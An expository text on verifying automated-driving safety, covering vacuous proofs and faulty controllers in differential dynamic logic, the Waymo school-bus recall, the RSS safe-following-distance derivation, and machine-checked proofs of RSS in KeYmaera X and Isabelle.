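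A modeller who notices this might try to repair it by adding an axiom that every command leads from a valid state to a valid state, but the axioms would then contradict each other. By the equation for the gap, holding speed at (2, 2) gives 0, and by the new axiom the result is at least 2, so 0 ≥ 2. In ordinary logic anything follows from a false statement, so a proof assistant would accept both "a car that always accelerates never crashes" and its opposite, and its output would look normal. The standard defence is to give a concrete example that satisfies all the axioms at once. Without the extra axioms, a toy car that brakes from (1, 2) to (0, 1) to (0, 0) is such an example. With both extra axioms there is none, because a car that keeps accelerating closes the gap by at least 1 per step, so the gap must eventually fall below 2.

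In differential dynamic logic a modeller would more likely write the assumption as a test, and then the same mistake looks different. Consider a car that always accelerates:

`g ≥ 0 → [(?(g ≥ 2); accelerate)*] g ≥ 0`

This formula is true because each round begins with a gap of at least 2 and uses up at most 2. A car at (2, 2) moves to (0, 2), where the test fails, so the logic discards every run that would have continued to a crash. The formula therefore certifies a car that never brakes, even though no axiom is contradictory.

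In the extreme case, the test can never succeed. The formula `[?false]P` is vacuously true for any P, because there are no runs after which P could fail. The diamond helps find both faults because a diamond formula is true only if a run exists. For the accelerating car, `⟨?(g ≥ 2); accelerate⟩ true` should hold in every state with *g* ≥ 0 but fails at gaps of 0 and 1, where the model stops and a real car would carry on.

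The rule "never move" also makes safety easy to prove, and people sometimes mention it together with vacuous proofs, but the fault is a different one. A toy car that stands still has runs, infinitely many of them, and none contains a collision. The theorem about it is true and has content. The car is merely useless, because "no collision" only forbids things and never requires the car to arrive. To rule this out, someone has to state and prove a second claim, for instance that from any gap at speed 0 the car can reach the obstacle and stop there:

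`g ≥ 0 ∧ v = 0 → ⟨drive*⟩ (g = 0 ∧ v = 0)`

Here *drive* stands for any one command that the envelope permits. The claim is true because the car can accelerate once, hold speed 1 until the gap is 0, and then brake. The envelope therefore allows the car to arrive, but it also allows the car to stand still, so a particular rule needs its own proof. A car that always takes the highest speed the envelope permits does arrive. From (6, 0), its gaps are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and then it stops.

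### Faulty controllers with valid proofs

Mistakes of this kind are easy to spot in a model with three speeds. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) showed that they also occur in a realistic model of an automated car, and that KeYmaera X accepts the resulting proofs.

The car must not drive past an obstacle in its lane. A nominal controller, which the model treats as a black box, requests an acceleration within certain bounds. The safety controller passes the request on if a test succeeds, and otherwise brakes as hard as it can. The obstacle's position comes from the perception software. The model allows any position that leaves the car enough room to stop when braking at a moderate rate *b*. This seems a fair assumption, because no controller can avoid something that appears directly in front of a moving car.

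The faulty safety controller tests only whether full acceleration until its next decision would take the car past the obstacle, which is one-step acceptability again. *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a stationary car is 1 metre from the obstacle, decides once a second, can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and has *b* = 3 m/s². Full acceleration for a second would take it exactly 1 metre, so the car passes the test. The nominal controller asks for 1.8 m/s², and a second later the car is 0.1 metres from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 m/s. To stop in time it would have to brake at 16.2 m/s², far beyond what ordinary tyres can do.

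The proof still succeeds. In the next round the model again allows only obstacles the car could stop for, which at 1.8 m/s means at least 0.54 metres away. It excludes the possibility that the obstacle stayed where it was. In effect, the obstacle moves out of the way whenever the car gets too close, so the controller never has to brake for it. Selvaraj and colleagues call this an exploiting controller.

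Their remedy is an extra formula for KeYmaera X to prove. Write ζ for the invariant, *s* for the car's state, *e* for the obstacle's present position, *e*₁ for its next one, and *R* for the moves the obstacle must always be free to make, here staying put or moving further away. The formula is

`∀s ∀e ∀e₁ (ζ(s, e) ∧ R(e, e₁) → ⟨env⟩ e = e₁)`

The extra formula requires that the surroundings be able to make any of those moves wherever the invariant holds. With the invariant "the car is not past the obstacle", the formula is false, which shows that the invariant is too weak. Selvaraj and colleagues then try a stronger one, *v*² ≤ 2*b* times the distance to the obstacle, which is the braking condition from the stopped-lorry proof. The formula now holds, but the faulty controller does not preserve the invariant, so the proof correctly fails.

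A correct controller also has to check that the car could still stop after a second of full acceleration. With the same numbers, accelerating from standstill and then stopping takes 1.67 metres, so at 1 metre the car stays where it is. The corrected controller preserves the stronger invariant, but both it and the faulty controller have proofs with the weak one, so such a proof cannot distinguish them.

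An older piece of modelling advice handles the simplest cases by giving the surroundings a default option, such as doing nothing, that no test can remove. Adding this option to the toy model lets the accelerating car continue from (0, 2) into the obstacle, which removes the false reassurance. Selvaraj and colleagues proved that requiring the obstacle to be able to stay put has the same effect. Their own condition is more general and can also require the obstacle to be free to move in other ways.

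In another faulty model, the assumptions leave the safety controller nothing to do. Selvaraj and colleagues assume that the nominal controller never requests an acceleration that would take the car further, by the next decision, than its current braking distance. Together with the assumption about the obstacle, this prevents a collision within each round whichever command the safety controller passes on. They call this an unchallenged controller. They do not mention that the assumption also keeps the car from ever moving. The car starts at rest, where its braking distance is zero, so every request to start moving is ruled out.

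Selvaraj and colleagues expose the fault by deleting the safety controller from the loop and asking whether the invariant can then fail. If it can't, the proof has established nothing about the safety controller. Checking that the model has at least one successful run does not expose the fault, because the model has many such runs. For larger models, Selvaraj and colleagues offer a variant that examines the assumptions and the motion separately, which makes it easier to find the part responsible.

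They also applied both checks to someone else's verified model of the European Train Control System, in which a radio centre tells each train how far it may go. The model passed both. They call this unsurprising, since its designers had looked for a strong invariant from the start, but it shows that the checks work on more than their own example.

The stronger invariant corresponds to what control engineers call the maximal control invariant set, the largest set of states in which some choice of commands can keep the system forever. For the toy car, this set contains every state with a gap of at least 0 except (0, 2). In the braking example, Selvaraj and colleagues found that the invariant they needed describes exactly the maximal set for that system. Formulas for such sets exist for some simple systems, so an engineer could look up a candidate invariant instead of guessing one.

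These checks reduce the risk but do not remove it. The modeller still has to decide which moves the obstacle must be free to make, and one who forgets that obstacles can roll backwards will leave that out of the check too. Selvaraj and colleagues cover two kinds of modelling error and say that others need attention. If the checks miss an exploiting controller, a runtime monitor would not make up for it, because it would detect the broken assumption only after the car had made its unsafe move.

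### What "no collision" leaves out

In every example so far, "unsafe" has meant a collision. But a car can avoid all collisions and still drive unacceptably, as Waymo's robotaxis did around school buses in the autumn of 2025.

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had failed to do so. The investigation concerned whether the system could follow traffic laws on school buses (NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). By late November the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children get on and off buses. NHTSA passed this request on to Waymo in an email and asked about a software fix (Topka,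 *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). In one of the Austin cases, the car reportedly stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

In a recall filing of 10 December 2025 covering 3,067 vehicles, Waymo explained why some of its cars had moved off while a school bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The software had features to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. An update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users intended. In some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus, the software then classified the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off. Waymo knew of 12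 traffic citations for this and of no collisions.

A theorem that the car never collides would have been true of every one of those drives. When Waymo announced the recall, Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quoted its statement that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That is a strong record, but crash statistics, like the theorem, don't show whether the cars stop for buses.

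A modeller can include the law in the definition of "acceptable". The state needs a new entry for whether a bus has its signals on, and while they are on, the model can treat the bus as an obstacle that the car must not pass. For the toy car the mathematics stays the same, with *g* as the gap to the bus, so "always brake" keeps the car within the law from every state with *g* ≥ *v*(*v* − 1)/2. If the signals come on when the car is at (0, 2), no rule can stop it in time, so the requirement needs an exception for that case.

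Formalising the law would also have exposed the conflict in Waymo's software. "Never hold up a priority vehicle" and "stay stopped for a school bus" can both apply to a car in front of a bus. If both apply, the car has no acceptable command, and a proof that every state has an acceptable command cannot succeed until somebody decides which requirement gives way. Waymo made that decision by changing the software so that it no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. The company finished installing the change on 17 November 2025.

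*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, describes another violation, in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up pupils. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers passed the same bus. Software with a rule never to pass a bus with active signals would have issued the same command, because its input about the signals was wrong.

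In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after the software fix. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later violations, and it has made no finding yet. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If most of the later cases resemble the one in January, a stricter definition of "acceptable" would have prevented few of them.

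## A worked proof: the safe following distance

The obstacle in the toy model stood still, but in traffic it is usually another car, which is moving and may brake at any time. RSS starts with the simplest such case, in which one car follows another in a single lane that neither can leave.

### The worst case

The rear car must be able to stop behind the front car, whatever the front car does within limits set by four numbers. The derivation uses the example values below throughout.

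| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | The longest the rear car takes to start braking (its response time) | 1 s |
| a_accel | The hardest the rear car accelerates during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| a_minbrake | The rate at which the rear car is guaranteed to brake afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| a_maxbrake | The hardest the front car brakes | 8 m/s² |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a gap safe if the cars cannot collide while both stay within these limits and the rear car brakes to a stop. To test a gap, it is enough to check the worst case. The front car brakes at 8 m/s², while the rear car, already accelerating, keeps accelerating for a full second and then brakes at only 4 m/s². In every other permitted case, the front car is at least as fast at each moment as in the worst case and the rear car is no faster, so the gap is never smaller.

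Suppose that both cars are driving at 20 m/s.

1. During the response time the rear car covers 20 × 1 + ½ × 3 × 1² = 21.5 metres. Its speed rises to 23 m/s.
2. Braking from 23 m/s at 4 m/s² takes another 23² / (2 × 4) = 66.1 metres, so the rear car covers 87.6 metres in all.
3. The front car stops after 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.
4. The gap has to make up the difference, which is 62.6 metres.

With *v_r* for the rear car's speed and *v_f* for the front car's, the same steps give the general formula:

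`d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)² / (2·a_minbrake) − v_f² / (2·a_maxbrake))`

The maximum with 0 matters when the front car is much faster. If the rear car is doing 10 m/s and the front car 30 m/s, the rest of the formula gives −23.6 metres, because the front car would stop well beyond the rear car even in the worst case. The maximum makes the required distance 0, so the rear car only has to be behind the front car.

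Of the 62.6 metres, 25 come from the difference between the two braking rates, 20 from the response time, and 17.6 from the possibility that the rear car is accelerating. With Hasuo's example values of 0.3 seconds for the response time and 2 m/s² for the acceleration, the distance falls to about 34 metres. He also reads *a_minbrake* as the hardest *comfortable* braking, so the car can brake harder if necessary.

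Driver-assistance systems typically used fixed rules of thumb instead, such as a two-second gap (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019, *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*). At 20 m/s, that is 40 metres. In the worst case above, a car following at that distance would hit the stopped front car at about 13.5 m/s, or 48 km/h.

### Why comparing the stopping points is enough

The calculation compares only the places where the two cars come to rest. It would be wrong if the cars could collide earlier and still have stopping points in the right order. The worst case from 62.6 metres runs like this:

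| Time | Front car's speed | Rear car's speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 62.6 m |
| 1 s | 12 m/s | 23 m/s | 57.1 m |
| 2.5 s | 0 | 17 m/s | 36.1 m |
| 6.75 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bumpers just touch at the end, so strictly speaking the gap has to be a little larger than the formula's value.

Once the rear car is as fast as the front car, it stays at least as fast until it stops, because the front car loses speed at 8 m/s² and the rear car at no more than 4. From that moment the gap only shrinks. If the rear car starts slower, the gap grows first and may shrink later. Either way, the gap is smallest at the start or when the rear car has stopped, and the formula covers both cases.

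This argument needs *a_minbrake* to be smaller than *a_maxbrake*. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use that condition in their proof but do not state it in the lemma, so someone who copies only the formula can miss it. Koopman and colleagues point out that the formula can give an unsafe distance when the condition fails. If the two braking rates are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, the formula gives a safe distance of 4.6 metres for two cars at 20 m/s. But the gap shrinks by 3.5 metres during the response time, after which the rear car is 7 m/s faster. It hits the front car about 0.16 seconds later, although its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's.

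Koopman and colleagues correct this by adding the distance lost during the response time to the distance lost from then until the speeds are equal, and using the sum whenever it is larger than the original formula's value. Here the sum is 3.5 + 6.1 = 9.6 metres.

An engineer can also avoid the problem by keeping *a_maxbrake* at 8 and *a_minbrake* at 4. Because these are upper and lower limits, they already cover a car with excellent brakes behind a lorry with poor ones. The problem arises when someone enters each vehicle's actual braking rate to shorten the gap.

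*Vision Zero* (2019), a later paper from Mobileye, drops the assumption of constant braking rates and allows each car any "braking profile", a curve of speed over time that ends in a stop. A gap is safe for two profiles if cars that follow them stop without colliding. This definition can describe brakes that take time to build up force, but the simple formula no longer applies, so the distance has to be calculated for each profile.

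*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) uses KeYmaera X to prove that any gap smaller than the one given by the original formula allows a collision, so the distance cannot be shortened without changing the four numbers.

### The proper response

RSS calls a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than the safe distance. For two cars at 20 m/s, that happens as soon as the gap falls below 62.6 metres, even if the front car is cruising along and nobody is braking. From that moment the rear car must follow the proper response:

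- During the response time it may drive as it likes, but must not accelerate harder than *a_accel*.
- After the response time it must brake at *a_minbrake* or harder for as long as the situation is dangerous.
- If it has stopped and the situation is still dangerous, it must not start again.

The front car has a duty too, which is not to brake harder than *a_maxbrake*.

The proper response can be very mild. Suppose the rear car lets the gap slip to 62 metres and holds its speed during its one-second response time. It then brakes at 4 m/s², slowing to 19.9 m/s after a fortieth of a second. The safe distance at that speed is just under 62 metres, so the car may stop braking. The response is harsh only when the gap is far too short, for instance because the front car is braking hard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intend these limits for extreme cases and want the ordinary planning software to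 drive so that the car rarely reaches them.

### The induction

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always follows the proper response never hits the car in front from behind, provided that the front car never brakes harder than *a_maxbrake* and never drives backward. They divide the drive at times *t*₀ = 0, *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, and show that no collision happens between consecutive times and that the situation is not dangerous at any of these times from *t*₁ on.

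| Interval | What the rear car does | Why there is no collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to *t*₁ | Stands still, then drives off at *t*₁ | A standing car hits nobody, and the front car does not drive backward |
| *tᵢ* to *t_b* | Drives freely until the situation becomes dangerous at *t_b* | The gap is never smaller than the safe distance |
| *t_b* to *t_e* | Follows the proper response until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, at *t_e* | The definition of the safe distance rules it out |
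| *t_e* to *tᵢ*₊₁, if the car has stopped | Stands still until it drives off again | A standing car hits nobody, and the front car does not drive backward |

The rear car may drive off only when the situation is not dangerous, so *t*₁ and every later departure are safe moments. If the gap becomes safe again before the car has stopped, *t_e* is the next time in the sequence. If the situation never becomes dangerous after some *tᵢ*, no collision can follow, because the gap would have to fall below the safe distance first.

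Most of the assumptions matter between *t_b* and *t_e*. At *t_b* the gap has only just shrunk to the safe distance, so the worst-case calculation applies to the speeds at that moment. The calculation depends on all four numbers, so if the front car brakes harder than 8 m/s², for example, the rear car may hit it. The rear car also has to detect *t_b*, so it needs correct values for the gap and both speeds.

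The proof also relies on there being a single lane. If a third car could cut in, the gap might jump from 80 metres to 15 without passing through 62.6, and the rear car would begin its response with too little room. The safe distance would then no longer guarantee that the cars don't collide.

The assumption that cars never drive backward means the front car cannot reverse into a stationary rear car, and it lets the worst-case calculation keep the front car at the place where it stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of two cars driving slowly up a hill, where the front one slows down, rolls back and hits the one behind. They think common sense would hold the front car responsible, so they do not want a rule that requires the rear car to guard against this.

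They later drop the assumption by adding a separate safe distance for cars moving towards each other. This distance leaves room for both cars to respond and brake. With the example numbers and both cars at 20 m/s, it is 175 metres. If one car is driving against the direction of the lane, it has to brake harder than the other.

At every moment in the worst case above, the rear car, braking at 4 m/s² from then on, would stop no further along than the front car braking at 8 m/s². The machine-checked versions of the proof use this condition as their invariant. At the start it requires a gap of 25 metres, and one second later it requires 57.1, which is exactly the gap that is left. The extra 37.6 metres in the safe distance allow for the response time. The safe distance itself is not an invariant, because after that second the safe distance for the new speeds is 100 metres and the gap is only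 57.

The induction as written also has a small flaw. If the situation switched between safe and dangerous faster and faster, the times *tᵢ* could converge to some moment and never get past it, and the induction would not cover the rest of the drive. A shorter argument avoids this. Suppose a collision happens, and take the last moment before it when the situation was not dangerous. From then on the rear car followed the proper response without a break, and it started with a safe gap, so by the definition of the safe distance it cannot have collided. Crisafulli and colleagues found other steps in the published proof that fail, but they proved the theorem in Isabelle with the stronger invariant.

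### Several cars in one lane

Under RSS, a car in traffic can consider the other cars one at a time. Each car ahead sets an upper limit on the acceleration of the car behind, say 3 m/s² if it is at a safe distance and −4 m/s² if it is too close. The car behind obeys the lowest limit, which satisfies all the others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a "star-shape" calculation, since it uses only the lines from one car to each of the others. The amount of computation grows with the number of cars, not with the number of combinations of actions they might take.

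The cars behind require only that a car brake no harder than 8 m/s². This never conflicts with the duty to brake at 4 m/s² or harder, so every state has an acceptable command, and the proof for two cars applies to each pair in the lane separately. Isabelle has confirmed the result for any number of cars.

This proof would not work if RSS also required the front car to accelerate at 1 m/s² or more when another vehicle approaches fast from behind. The extra rule does no harm with only two cars, but a car between a braking lorry and a speeding car would have to brake at 4 m/s² and accelerate at 1 m/s² at the same time, which is impossible. To resolve such conflicts, a controller would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes more computing, and the safety proof would need a different method. Making the rear car solely responsible for keeping its distance matches the common view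 of who is to blame for a rear-end crash, and it also keeps the proof simple.

### Sideways distance

Cars on a multi-lane road can also collide from the side, so RSS defines a second safe distance with its own limits on acceleration and braking. In the worst case, both cars accelerate sideways towards each other during the response time and then brake until their sideways speed is zero. The safe distance must still leave at least a small gap μ between them.

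RSS includes the allowance μ because cars always sway a little in their lane, so their sideways speed never stays at exactly zero. It counts the sideways speed as zero if the car returns to its present sideways position before it has moved μ/2 away from it.

Suppose the response time is 1 second, sideways acceleration is up to 0.2 m/s², sideways braking is 0.8 m/s² and μ is 10 centimetres. Two cars driving straight ahead side by side might each drift 12.5 centimetres, so they need 35 centimetres between them. If one is already moving towards the other at 0.5 m/s, it could cover 91 centimetres before it stops drifting, so the cars need 1.13 metres between them.

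RSS calls a situation dangerous only when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, because they can't collide otherwise. Cars passing each other in neighbouring lanes have no lengthwise gap, but they are not in danger while the sideways gap is safe. A car 70 metres behind another in the same lane is also safe because of its lengthwise gap, even though there is no sideways gap.

When a situation becomes dangerous, the proper response applies to the direction that became unsafe last. If two cars are side by side and one drifts over, the cars must stop moving towards each other sideways, and neither has to brake. If one car is behind the other and the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake. The direction that was safe until a moment ago still has enough room for the response to work, and avoiding contact in one direction is enough to avoid the collision.

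This also covers cutting in. When a car moves into a spot 15 metres ahead of another at 20 m/s, the lengthwise gap is already too short, so the sideways gap is the last to become unsafe. The duty then falls on the car moving over, which has to stop moving sideways. The sideways gap shrinks gradually, without the sudden jump that the single-lane proof had to exclude.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then prove that if all the lanes of a road have the same geometry and all the cars on it comply with the proper response at all times, there are no collisions. The proof repeats the induction for every pair of cars. A dangerous episode now ends when one of the two gaps is safe again or when the cars have stopped approaching each other in one direction.

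The lemma needs more cooperation between cars than the single-lane theorem, where the rear car's own behaviour is almost enough. In the lemma, the duty often falls on the other car, and if that car keeps moving over, the lemma no longer applies. The lemma also requires that the duties never contradict each other. A car with a neighbour close on each side can satisfy its duties to both by reducing its sideways speed to zero, as long as its duty to each neighbour is only to brake movement *towards* that neighbour. The published definition isn't explicit about this for a car that is already moving away.

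### Where routes cross

The lemma does not cover junctions, roundabouts or motorway merges, because "lengthwise" and "sideways" are different directions for different cars there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show the conflict this causes for a car that has one neighbour on a straight route and another on a differently shaped route that overlaps it. The car must go straight on to avoid moving sideways towards the first neighbour, but it must follow the middle of the other route to avoid moving sideways towards the second.

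Right of way is also a problem. To a driver on a main road, a car approaching on a side road at a right angle seems to be moving sideways very fast. Under the multi-lane rules the sideways gap would be unsafe, and the driver might have to slow down for a car that is about to stop at a stop sign.

The paper's solution is to measure each car's motion along its own route. The car closer to the area where the routes overlap counts as the one in front. Two cars then have a safe lengthwise distance if any of these conditions holds:

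- A car without priority could accelerate through its response time, brake, and still stop before it enters the other route.
- One car is in front, and the other could stay behind it even if the front one braked as hard as it is allowed to.
- The two cars cannot reach any shared point at the same time, whatever they do within their limits.

With the example numbers, a car on a side road at 10 m/s meets the first condition if it is more than 32.6 metres from the main road. Traffic on the main road can ignore it until then. If it comes any closer without braking, only the side-road car must brake. The second condition allows a car to join a busy main road if the car coming up behind has room to stop. If only the third condition held before the danger arose, both cars must brake.

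In this version, the car's only duties are to brake along its own route or across it. The car with two neighbours now has to slow down for one and stop drifting towards the other, and it can do both. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the induction still works for crossing routes, but they say only that this is easy to verify and do not write out the proof. Their published case for junctions is therefore weaker than their case for a single lane.

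## Proofs checked by computer, from one lane to junctions

A proof assistant rejects a proof until someone supplies every missing step, including those a human reader can let pass as "easy to verify". In *Adaptive Cruise Control*, Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011) used one to check part of a proof about following distances, six years before Mobileye published RSS. Later groups checked RSS itself this way and confirmed most of the claims, but not all of the published reasoning.

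### What a proof assistant checks

Isabelle builds every theorem from a small core of logical rules, so a bug elsewhere may block a correct proof but should not let a false one pass. KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, relies on more than its own core, because it sends questions about real arithmetic to the algebra program Mathematica and accepts the answers.

Both rule out gaps in the reasoning, such as a forgotten case or an unstated condition. For example, the original RSS lemma omits the condition that the guaranteed braking rate must not exceed the hardest braking rate. Every formal version described below states this condition, because the proof could not be completed without it.

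A proof assistant can't check whether a definition means what its author intended. For example, the Isabelle files of Crisafulli and colleagues define a relation between two vehicles called "collision" that holds exactly when their bodies have no point in common, meaning they have *not* collided. Isabelle accepted the definition because it doesn't check whether a name fits what it defines. A theorem that two cars never satisfy this relation would guarantee that they always overlap. The safety theorems aren't affected, because they use another definition.

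### The argument the proofs share

The computer-checked proofs about following another car all depend on the invariant from the worked proof. The rear car must be behind the front car, and it must also stop behind the front car's stopping point if it brakes at the guaranteed 4 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s².

The invariant survives for these reasons:

- The front car's stopping point never moves backward. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² it drives exactly to that point, and anything gentler takes it further.
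- The rear car's stopping point never moves forward while the car brakes at 4 m/s² or harder.
- If the rear car instead accelerates from 20 m/s at 3 m/s² for a full second, its stopping point moves forward by just the 37.6 metres that the safe distance allows for the response time.

A controller that brakes whenever the gap is below the safe distance therefore keeps the stopping points in order. The rest of the proof deals with awkward cases. A car may stop partway through a time step. The front car may also be so fast that its stopping point is far ahead anyway, in which case the order of the stopping points alone doesn't keep the cars apart.

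### Any number of cars, and cars that join the lane

Loos and colleagues wanted to prove that a whole motorway is safe if every car on it uses adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car ahead. This is difficult because sensible local decisions can conflict. To make room for a car changing lanes, one could ask the car in front of the gap to speed up and the car behind the gap to slow down. But if two cars merge at the same time, one just ahead of a third car and one just behind it, the third car is asked to do both.

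Their controller avoids this, as RSS does, by never obliging a car to accelerate. A car may always brake, and a stationary car may stay where it is. It may choose any other acceleration only if

`x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·v_f) < x_l + v_l²/2B`

Here *x* and *v* are position and speed, and *f* and *l* mark the follower and the leader. *A* is the maximum acceleration, *b* the guaranteed braking rate, *B* the maximum braking rate and ε the longest reaction time. Multiplying out the brackets gives the RSS safe distance, term for term.

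They built the proof in four stages:

| Stage | What the model contains | How they proved it |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars | A leader and a follower in one lane | In KeYmaera |
| One lane | Any number of cars in a fixed order | Written derivation |
| One lane with traffic joining | Cars that may appear and disappear | Written derivation |
| Motorway | Any number of lanes, with cars moving between them | Written derivation |

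The two-car proof has 15 cases, for the different combinations of braking, coasting and accelerating. KeYmaera needed one important hint, an inequality like the one above but with the time elapsed so far in place of the full reaction time. With that hint and only small interventions by a person, it could prove the worst case, in which the leader brakes fully while the follower accelerates fully. The milder cases followed from the worst one.

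A short argument extends the two-car proof to a whole lane. Car 1 can stop behind the point where car 2 would stop if it braked hard. If car 2 braked gently, it would travel at least as far and still stop behind the point where car 3 would stop if it braked hard. So car 1 is also safely behind car 3 and, by repetition, behind every car ahead. Each car needs to track only the one directly in front. Reaction delays don't add up along the queue, whereas in some other designs they do and can cause a crash in a long line of closely spaced cars. The argument doesn't depend on how the cars brake or accelerate, so an engineer who replaces the cruise control has to redo only the two-car proof.

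To handle cars joining a lane, Loos and colleagues give each car a marker that records whether it is in the lane. A car may leave at any time but may enter only if the invariant holds with both the car ahead and the car behind. When all the cars travel at 20 m/s, a gap of just over 25 metres is enough.

That gap is too short for a real car. The model lets a car enter only when every car in the lane is about to choose a new acceleration, so the car behind starts to brake as soon as the newcomer appears. A real car might be accelerating at 3 m/s² and need a full second to react. If the newcomer entered 26 metres ahead of it and immediately braked at 8 m/s², the car behind would hit it at about 17 m/s (61 km/h). Requiring the full safe distance of 62.6 metres for entry would remove the problem but make merging in dense traffic much harder. Loos and colleagues list time synchronisation and asynchronous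 sensors among their future work.

In the motorway model, a car changing lanes exists in both lanes until it has moved over completely. The model does not describe the steering. The paper combines the lanes by arguing that each lane's controller can run independently because no two controllers set the same variable. This seems to overlook the car between two lanes, whose single acceleration is set by both lanes' controllers. Requiring an acceleration that both controllers permit would probably repair the theorem, and one always exists because both permit braking. A machine check of this last stage would have required the proof to state that condition.

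### Errors in the RSS proof

Crisafulli and colleagues translated RSS into a rule for Isabelle. If the gap is at least the safe distance, a car may choose any acceleration between −8 and 3 m/s². Otherwise, it must choose an acceleration between −8 and −4 m/s². They proved that any number of cars in a lane that follow the rule never collide, provided they satisfy the invariant at the start and none is moving backward.

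Along the way they found that Mobileye's published proof does not work as written. Their report describes four problems:

| Part of the published proof | Problem |
|---|---|
| The rear car brakes and the front car accelerates | The proof infers from the order of the cars at the start and end of an interval that they did not collide in between |
| Both cars brake | The same inference |
| The rear car comes to a stop | The position follows a different formula from that moment on, and the proof does not deal with the change properly |
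| The response time | The proof also uses it as the length of its own time steps |

The inference about the interval is false. For example, a car driving at 10 m/s is 2.6 metres behind one driving at 2 m/s. For one second the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² while the front car accelerates at 3 m/s². At the end of that second the front car is 10 centimetres ahead, but after about 0.7 seconds the rear car would have been 31 centimetres past it, so they would have collided. RSS never allows this starting position, since at these speeds the invariant alone requires 12.25 metres, so the theorem is still true even though this step in its proof is false.

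Stopping causes trouble because the usual braking formula has the car reverse after it halts. A car that brakes from 2 m/s at 8 m/s² stops after a quarter of a second, but the formula applied over a whole second puts it two metres behind where it started. According to Crisafulli and colleagues, the RSS paper mentions this difficulty but does not resolve it.

The response time is a property of the car, and engineers have to show that their value for it is right. The time step is only part of the proof, which must hold however short the steps are. The Isabelle version separates the two by allowing steps of any length shorter than the response time. Crisafulli and colleagues trace most of the errors to an unstated assumption that everything changes linearly during the response time.

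They also criticise RSS more generally. In a configuration they call realistic, with a response time of 0.1 seconds, cars at 133 km/h have to stay almost 60 metres apart, and they doubt that such distances fit Mobileye's claims about bends and obstacles. The objection is not very strong, because a car at that speed covers 60 metres in 1.6 seconds, which is less than the common two-second rule requires.

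The Isabelle model also has a weakness, noted in a French comment in the proof file. Every car decides using current positions and speeds, whereas the comment suggests that a real car's information is one response time old. In the model, a car that finds the gap too small brakes at once, and the response time only limits how long a car may keep the same acceleration before deciding again. The theorem therefore covers two cars that start 26 metres apart at 20 m/s, although a car that took a second to respond might crash in that situation. A proof closer to RSS would start from the safe distance and let the rear car keep accelerating for the whole response time after the gap has become too small.

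Crisafulli and colleagues estimate that the proofs took about three person-months. They run to 400 lines for two cars, 450 for any number of cars and 570 for an improved version of the rule. Isabelle checks everything and typesets the report in 55 seconds on a laptop, so nearly all the work is in writing the proofs. The cases in the proof also give a list of situations to try in road tests, such as a rear car that stops within one step while the front car keeps moving. Because the proof covers every case, the list includes every type of situation in the model.

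### How short the distance can be

The improved rule, which they call RSS+, came out of the proof work. Ordinary RSS assumes that the rear car accelerates as hard as it can throughout its response time. But the controller knows which acceleration it is about to choose, and can use that value in the formula instead of 3 m/s². For two cars at 20 m/s and a one-second response time, the required gap becomes:

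| Acceleration the rear car chooses | Gap it needs |
|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 62.6 m |
| 0 (hold speed) | 45 m |
| −2 m/s² | 34.5 m |
| −4 m/s² | 25 m |

At a gap of 50 metres, ordinary RSS requires the car to brake at 4 m/s² or harder, while RSS+ lets it hold its speed. Under RSS+, the car no longer has to alternate between braking and accelerating near the boundary. Crisafulli and colleagues proved that RSS+ permits every command that RSS permits, so the safety of RSS follows from the safety of RSS+.

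This result is compatible with the theorem by Strauss and Mitsch that any gap below the RSS safe distance allows a collision. They proved the theorem in KeYmaera X with a diamond formula, using the worst case behind the RSS formula as the run that ends in a collision. The results are compatible because that run breaks the rules of RSS+, under which a car that is too close may not choose full acceleration.

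The theorem counts any contact as a collision. If the gap is one centimetre short of 62.6 metres, the worst case ends in contact at 0.28 m/s (1 km/h). If it is one metre short, the contact speed is 2.8 m/s (10 km/h). The distance is therefore the shortest that prevents all contact, and a rule that only had to prevent injuries could use a shorter one.

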